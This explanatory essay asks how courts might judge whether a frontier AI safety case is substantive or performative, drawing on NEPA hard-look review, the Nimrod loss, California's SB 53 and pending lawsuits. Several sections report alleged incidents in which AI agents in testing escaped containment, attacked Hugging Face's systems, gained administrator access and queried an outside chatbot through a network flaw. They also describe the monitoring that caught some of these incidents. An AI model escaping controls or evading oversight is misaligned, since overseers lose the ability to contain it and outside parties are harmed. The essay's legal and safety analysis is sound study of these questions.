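# How courts could tell a substantive frontier AI safety case from a performative one

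## What a safety case is, and what courts mean by a hard look

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have now started to write them too, usually to support a decision to continue training a model, let staff use it, or release it. The people who write them tend to work for the company that wants to go ahead. An outside reader, who may eventually be a judge, has to work out whether anyone weighed the evidence or whether the document was written only to justify a decision already made.

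American judges have long practice at a similar task. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans before acting, and for some fifty years opponents of mines, dams and highways have argued in court that particular studies were boilerplate. Judges require the agency to take a "hard look" at the consequences. No statute requires courts to apply that standard to an AI company's safety case. The argument for borrowing it depends on how much safety cases have in common with environmental studies.

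### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Engineers often shorten the list to "claims, arguments and evidence", treating the objective as the top claim. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors guidance on what to expect of each of the three.

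Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. Its top claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, and this breaks down into a series of red lines, each a dangerous capability that the model must not have. As evidence, the developer supplies its capability test results, the scripts that produced them, reports from outside testers who attacked the model, and a record of how experts chose the red lines. The scope includes a margin for gains from better prompting, added software and some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

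The parts of a safety case can fail separately. If the red lines are in the wrong place, even accurate tests don't show that the system is safe. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues insist that a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices is not a safety case. Somebody has to explain why the evidence is enough, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe until shown otherwise. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come to AI from safety engineering and law, point out that one published AI template skips this step. It claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

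A safety case also differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and for the safeguards each level of risk requires. The framework applies to all the developer's models, while a safety case covers only one. A developer can base a safety case on its framework by arguing that the model stays under every threshold in it. That argument alone shows only that the developer followed its own rules, and according to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must also defend the thresholds.

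Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following set design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a firm could follow every rule without thinking through the safety of the whole system. The safety case made the operator responsible for that thinking and gave it the burden of proof. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners think it is effective. They also cite critics who say that safety cases create false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review.

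### What AI developers do now

OpenAI's move towards safety cases followed an accident. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", though it admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

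*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect. All these people except perhaps the auditors answer to OpenAI, which is a serious weakness. Still, a later reader can compare the dissent with the reply, and many safety documents offer no such comparison.

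OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The same report describes an incident that was evidence against a safety claim about containment. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes after that, and the job stopped two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two more barriers.

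Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases, though they go by a different name. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version effective from July 8, sets out their contents, procedures and external review. The company committed to a report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists what the reports include: threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with power over the company's board, has been able to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Publishing on a schedule makes the reports harder to assess as safety cases. A safety case is made for a particular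 decision about a particular system, and anyone asking whether the analysis could have changed the decision must first know which decision that was.

Some safety engineers are critical of this work. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the discipline behind it. In aerospace, an engine is safe to fly because of choices its designers made and recorded from the first drawing onwards, and testing is one late step among many. The approach in most of the AI literature, they say, is to build the model, test it shortly before deployment, and call it safe because the developers found nothing wrong. They credit the rigour of the tests and do not accuse the researchers of setting out to produce rubber stamps, but they worry that the method could become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone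 already believed.

### The Nimrod, and what "performative" means

The best-documented example of paper safety comes from the loss of the RAF Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, on September 2, 2006. All 14 people on board died. Leaked fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, as Charles Haddon-Cave recalled in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil industry. He was a barrister when he led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

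The aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, reports that the work took four years. Haddon-Cave found the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

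The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. They left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Among these was Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct. Army Technology reported that the ministry's project team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", and that George Baber, who had led the team, later accepted in evidence that a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

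Risktec notes that earlier incidents should have served as a warning, and Haddon-Cave concluded that with proper care the safety case's authors would have found the fire risk, dealt with it and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes a passage that attributes the failure to "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". Haddon-Cave also gives a more structural explanation in the chapter that UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13* reproduces. He describes an organisation whose resources shrank between 1998 and 2006 while the demands on it grew, and whose managers neither tracked trends in fuel leaks nor analysed past duct failures. The Review found problems beyond the Nimrod too, in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases.

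Safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander later named the general condition in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). A safety activity has probative value, in their sense, if people can learn something from it about how safe the system is. Probative blindness occurs when an activity raises confidence without having probative value. People hold the meetings, fill in the forms and come away reassured, although no result they were likely to get would have changed their minds.

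Under that idea, a safety case is performative if its authors would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence showed, so that the case could not have changed the decision. Whether a case is performative does not depend on whether its conclusion is true. The Nimrod safety case would have been just as empty if no leak had ever reached the pipe, and a careful team can do honest work and still get the answer wrong. A performative case also does not require bad faith, since most people who assume that a thing is "safe anyway" sincerely believe it.

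The definition is hard for a court to apply because it depends on a counterfactual. Nobody can rerun the Nimrod project with worse evidence to see whether the authors would have grounded the fleet. A judge would have to infer the answer from signs such as hazards left open in a finished document, or a good track record used in place of analysis. An AI developer might similarly treat its next model as safe because its earlier models caused no catastrophe. This argument would be weaker than the one for the Nimrod, because the RAF was still flying the same type of aircraft.

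### What NEPA requires

NEPA mainly requires federal agencies to investigate the environmental effects of their actions. When an agency plans a major action, such as building something itself or licensing or funding someone else's project, it must ask whether the action will significantly affect the environment. If significant effects are reasonably foreseeable, the agency must write a detailed statement of them and consider alternatives. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Very few of them lead to a detailed statement.

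| Level of review | When an agency uses it | Usual limits | Rough share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action is of a type that normally has no significant effect | No further study, barring extraordinary circumstances | 95% or more |
| Environmental assessment (EA) | Significant effects look unlikely, or their significance is unknown | 75 pages, one year | About 4% |
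| Environmental impact statement (EIS) | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 150 to 300 pages, two years | 1% or less |

If an environmental assessment (EA) ends in a "finding of no significant impact", the agency never writes the longer environmental impact statement (EIS). Much of the litigation is therefore about which study, if any, the agency had to write. Challengers complain that it wrote no study at all, or that it played down an effect that should have triggered an EIS. Frontier developers make a similar early decision when they decide that a model falls below the threshold for their stricter safeguards. A performative analysis could cause harm at that stage, before anyone drafts the main document.

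NEPA requires an agency to study the effects of its action, but not to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." Once it had done the required study, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the area's entire mule deer herd would be lost. The law has changed since then. Congress amended the statute in 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 the White House council that had issued common NEPA regulations since 1978 withdrew them, leaving each agency to its own procedures. Older opinions therefore often rely on regulations that no longer exist.

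### Where the hard look came from

NEPA has no general provision for lawsuits, so challengers mostly sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Courts developed the hard look to give those words a more definite meaning, and they first did so outside environmental law.

In *Greater Boston Television Corp. v. FCC* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the broadcasting regulator's decision to take a valuable television licence from one company and give it to another. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that a court should step in when "a combination of danger signals" suggests that the agency "has not really taken a 'hard look' at the salient problems". The court found no such failure and upheld the decision. Leventhal's test relies on danger signals because a judge cannot observe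 whether officials thought seriously and has to infer it. Someone reading a safety case is in the same position.

The next year the same court decided *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the first major NEPA case. The commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, had new rules under which an environmental report accompanied each licence application through the process. But the hearing board did not have to consider the report unless somebody raised an environmental objection. Judge J. Skelly Wright asked what purpose there could be in passing folders, unopened, from one official to another, and the court sent the rules back. *Calvert Cliffs* is the closest the environmental cases come to a judicial description of a performative document. It shows that the fault need not lie in the text, because under these rules even an excellent report could go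 unread by everyone with power over the decision.

Leventhal extended the phrase "hard look" to environmental studies in 1972, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton*, and the Supreme Court adopted it in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a dispute over coal development on the northern Great Plains. A footnote in *Kleppe* limits the court to ensuring that the agency has taken a hard look at environmental consequences, and leaves the choice of what to do to the agency. The term there refers to the agency's examination, though lawyers sometimes cause confusion by using it for how closely the judge reads.

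What the check consists of became clearer in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), again not an environmental case. The federal car-safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, on the reasoning that manufacturers would mostly fit belts that drivers could detach. The justices agreed unanimously that the agency had gone wrong by never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The opinion lists four grounds on which a decision is arbitrary and capricious:

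1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to weigh.
2. It "entirely failed" to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. It gave an explanation that the evidence in front of it contradicts.
4. Its conclusion is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise can account for it.

The Congressional Research Service notes that courts apply the same list to NEPA studies and ask more generally whether the agency acted reasonably and reasonably explained its decision. They give the agency considerable deference, as the Supreme Court reminded them in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

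The middle two grounds look the most promising for safety cases. A judge reading the Nimrod file could have used either, because its authors had not properly assessed the fire hazard, and its certification of the aircraft contradicted its own contents, which left most of the hazards open or unclassified. The first ground is harder to apply because Congress has given AI developers no list of factors to weigh, although a statute or a company's own published framework might supply one. The fourth would probably catch only absurd cases, whereas a performative safety case can be entirely plausible, and its conclusion may even be correct most of the time.

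### How far the comparison goes

An EIS and a safety case are both forecasts about technical matters that a judge cannot master, and both come from a party with a reason to want a particular answer. Under NEPA, an agency that only licenses a project, rather than building it, may be less eager than the applicant. But since 2023 the statute has allowed the applicant to draft the study under the agency's supervision, which makes an EIS more like a safety case. With either document, the harm may come years after the decision or never, so a court cannot wait to see whether the forecast was right. It has to judge the reasoning on the information available at the time, as judges have done in NEPA cases for half a century.

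A safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, whereas an agency can lawfully approve a project even if its environmental impact statement reports that the project will do grave damage. A court that adopted only the hard-look standard used under the National Environmental Policy Act could therefore catch a developer that never examined a risk, but not one that examined the risk thoroughly, found it alarming and released the model anyway. Hard-look review tests for performative analysis, but courts would need a separate rule on how much risk is too much to address recklessness.

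The larger obstacle is jurisdictional. NEPA binds federal agencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review agency actions. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and neither statute requires them to study anything, record their reasons or answer public objections. A plaintiff who wants a judge to evaluate a developer's safety case therefore needs another legal basis for review, and the new state AI statutes may provide one.

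## How a safety case comes before a court

In an environmental lawsuit, the judge reviews the agency's study itself. A developer's safety case is more likely to reach court as evidence on another question, such as whether the company broke its own published rules, misled its customers or took too little care. The question depends on the claim the plaintiff brings, and a performative safety case would be much easier to catch under some claims than others.

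| Legal route | Who can bring the claim | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| State AI statute | In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty | Did the developer keep to its published framework, and were its statements about risk accurate, or at least honest and reasonable? |
| Unfair competition | State officials, and private parties who lost money or property | Was a business practice unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public? |
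| Public nuisance | Mainly public officials | Did the conduct interfere substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares? |
| Negligence | People the conduct harmed | Did the developer take reasonable care, and would care have prevented the harm? |
| Securities law | Investors | Did a statement to investors mislead them, including by what it left out? |
| Review of a regulator | Usually the company that the regulator acted against | Did the regulator get the law, the facts and the reasoning right? |

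### California's SB 53

The main state statute is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

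A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside assessors were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

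"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

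None of these documents has to be a safety case. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A judge applying SB 53 would therefore mostly compare a developer's conduct with its own promises.

A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. It is also liable for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework. It is not liable for such a statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances".

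This exception could let courts take a hard look under SB 53, because it protects a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case would probably have met the good-faith condition, since they sincerely thought the aircraft was safe. A court could still have found their assurance unreasonable because they had left so many hazards open. On that reading, whether a developer reasonably said that its model was safe depends on the work it did before saying so. A developer would answer that only the content of the statement has to be reasonable, however little work went into reaching it. No court has chosen between these readings. The words "under the circumstances" seem to favour the first, because what the company had checked is surely one of the circumstances.

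Enforcement is limited, since only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The Assembly committee's list of late amendments shows that the sponsors dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and took assessments of internal use out of public view. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, views the design more favorably. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and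 gives public bodies the power to check. But it also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The Office of Emergency Services does not approve models, so opponents of a release have no equivalent of a mining permit to challenge in court. SB 53 does let employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Such a suit could bring the drafting of a safety case before a judge, but the model's safety would be secondary to why the company punished the employee and whether the employee had reasonable cause for concern.

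### New York, Illinois and federal preemption

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have enacted laws built on the same three elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

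Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). For a court, this may be the most useful difference among the three statutes. A California judge who suspects that a safety case is hollow has to rely on the parties' experts, while an Illinois judge may have a report by someone who examined the company's practice before anybody sued. The report's value will depend on how much the company let the auditor see.

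Federal law could displace all three. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would still have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an act of Congress overrides the statute. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If Congress preempts state AI statutes, whether older and more general claims such as negligence survive will depend on the wording of the federal law.

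### A promise with two readings

When a statute holds a company to its own framework, a case can depend on a single ambiguous sentence. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 after the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that a "high" rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI held that the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high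 cybersecurity capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and it did not think this model had that ability. OpenAI set out this reading in its safety report on the model and, according to Fortune, described the reading as a clarification of ambiguous language. The state's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The watchdog reads OpenAI's promise as depending only on the "high" rating, which would mean OpenAI broke it on the day of release. OpenAI reads the promise as applying only if the model also had long-range autonomy. A court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to ask how the company knew the model lacked that autonomy. The watchdog's claim would probably fail if OpenAI had tested for autonomy and explained the result. But if OpenAI had simply assumed the answer, a judge might treat the assumption much as NEPA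 judges treat a conclusory finding of no significant impact.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Contract law often resolves ambiguity against whoever wrote the document, and a state lawyer could argue for the same approach because the developer could have written the framework clearly. The developer would ask the court to defer to its understanding of its own technical terms. An interpretation should be more credible if the developer published it before it was needed than if it first appeared with the release it is used to justify. The statute also requires a developer to publish any material modification of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and a "clarification" that changes when safeguards apply looks much like a modification.

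The good-faith exception covers only statements. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its framework, the exception would protect its statement that it had complied, but the failure to comply would still be a violation.

This way of enforcing promises favors vague ones, because it is easy to catch a company that skips a specific test it promised to run at a specific threshold, but almost impossible to catch one that promised only "appropriate measures." SB 53 only partly addresses this. It requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches each listed subject, so the Attorney General could argue that a sufficiently vague framework describes nothing and therefore doesn't comply.

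### *California v. OpenAI*

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit followed an investigation and a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains the state's allegations. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) notes that the case is new and no court has found the allegations true.

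The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them, with too little oversight, in an environment that was "flawed and exploitable". It says that during experiments OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the protections it builds into its public models. The complaint also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

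The complaint also alleges that this was part of a pattern. It says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", and that one group of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Barmann reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have recognised. Pusateri added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also pointed to safeguards it had strengthened after the attack, technical reports it had published, an independent report, and its notices to the affected organisations. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on the day of the filing that four outside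 evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. These steps may influence what a court orders, but they don't answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs base a claim of "unlawful" practices on violations of other statutes, so the caption doesn't rule out an argument based on SB 53. That argument would fit well with the state's allegation, reported by Headwaters Wire, that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for.

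SB 53 would have covered the incidents themselves less well. Under that statute, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee noted that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to events that cause harm. Developers might not have had to report dozens of escapes that injured nobody.

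The two claims in the caption make different parts of a safety case relevant. To prove a "fraudulent" practice, the state must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that anyone meant to deceive them. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. A safety case for the July test would show what evidence OpenAI had for those assurances. If the safety case relied on a design document and nobody had tried to break out of the environment, the state's claim would be much stronger.

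In a public nuisance case, a California court asks whether the defendant's conduct interfered with a right shared by the public, and whether the interference was substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, a state appeals court looked for proof that each company actually knew of the hazard. A candid safety case that recorded weaknesses in the test environment could help the state prove knowledge, whereas a performative one might let the company deny that it knew. OpenAI may also argue that an attack on one company's servers invades a private right, not a public one. The state's answer is its warning that rogue agents could reach power grids, hospitals and banks. Mills reports that this seems to be the first time a state has used nuisance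 law over the behaviour of AI agents in internal testing, so a judge will find few close precedents.

A legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI over the same attack under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. The quality of the safety analysis would matter less there, because the claim is about accessing a computer without permission, and being careful does not make the access permitted. The parties may well dispute whether OpenAI "knowingly" did what its agents did.

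### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On November 12, four days before the state sued, four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. Their only claim, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, is under that law, which the state also uses. Mills reports that they want the court to order a freeze on training and deployment.

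The complaint lists incidents that it attributes to the defendants' agents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of the rest of its opening relies on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue from such statements that the developers know they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

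The nonprofits' allegation is much broader than California's. The state alleges that one company's safeguards fell short of what it had promised and of what was safe, while the nonprofits allege that adequate safeguards do not exist for any company. If they are right, no safety case for a frontier model could succeed, and a judge would have little reason to examine how carefully a particular company had written one. Hard-look review fits the state's case better, because a court can use it to test the work behind a decision but not to settle whether a whole industry should stop.

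Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the work was not simply preparation for the lawsuit. The nonprofits may be able to rely on that decision.

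The same law might also open SB 53 to private plaintiffs. SB 53's penalties section lets only the Attorney General sue to recover "a civil penalty", but it does not mention injunctions, and the statute elsewhere provides that it does not limit remedies under existing law. A plaintiff with standing could argue that breaking a safety framework is "unlawful" and ask a court to order compliance rather than impose a penalty. A developer would reply that legislators who wrote "brought only by the Attorney General" plainly wanted a single enforcer. The California Supreme Court accepted an argument similar to the plaintiff's in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), even though Congress had removed the private right to sue under the banking statute in question. The argument is at least respectable for SB 53, but it remains untested.

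### Negligence

Someone injured by a model could sue its developer for negligence. The plaintiff would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Two of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

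B < P × L

Judges and juries rarely put numbers into this formula, but doing so shows why a safety case would matter. Suppose a release might cause a thousand deaths, and each life is valued at $10 million purely for illustration. If the yearly probability is one in ten million, as in Buhl and colleagues' example, the expected loss is $1,000 a year and hardly any safeguard is worth its cost. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and a developer that skipped a $1 million safeguard was negligent. The difference comes from P, and the developer explains in the safety case how it arrived at P.

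A safety case is only evidence of care, and neither it nor industry practice binds the court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners lost the barges they were towing in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners liable, because a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. A jury would give some weight to OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem, but that point would not be a complete defence.

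A company's own rules can be used as evidence against it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision caused by a police car, the California Supreme Court allowed the jury to see the police department's safety rules as evidence of what care required. A plaintiff could use a developer's safety framework in the same way. SB 53 may also help the plaintiff, because California law presumes that a defendant was negligent if they violated a statute, the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, and the person harmed was someone it was meant to protect.

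The causation test in negligence is close to the definition of a performative safety case. The plaintiff has to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the injury, which means showing what a proper analysis would have found and what the company would then have done. Haddon-Cave, for example, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. Causation is easier to prove when the missing analysis was routine and the safeguard was cheap.

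Under this route, a performative safety case normally gives nobody a claim until someone has been hurt. Purely financial loss is often not enough. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Many of the losses from a cyberattack would also be purely financial.

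Honest analysis also carries a legal risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a product liability case over a burning Ford Pinto, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages partly because managers knew from Ford's crash tests that the fuel tank was dangerous and had not paid for an inexpensive fix. Ford got into trouble for knowing about the danger and doing nothing. A developer that records a danger and then deals with it has good evidence of care, and one that avoided looking has to explain why. Still, a company's lawyers could conclude from the case that it is safer not to write dangers down, which creates pressure to keep documents bland. A court that wants candid safety cases will have to take care not to treat every recorded doubt as an admission of fault.

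### Investors and the inquiry behind an opinion

The closest legal test for whether an assurance was performative is in securities law. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes. When the company sold shares to the public, its registration statement said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued.

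They relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for an untrue statement of material fact in a registration statement, or for omitting a fact needed to keep the statement from misleading. Investors do not have to prove intent. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor takes it to imply something about how the speaker formed it. Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Even if the belief is genuine, the statement may mislead investors, who would expect a company to have taken legal advice before saying this in a formal document.

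But the court said that an opinion is not misleading merely because the company left out a fact that pointed the other way, since investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence. The investor has to identify particular facts about the inquiry the company did or did not make, or the knowledge it did or did not have, and show that omitting them made the opinion misleading to someone reading it fairly and in context. Kagan warned that this would be no small task.

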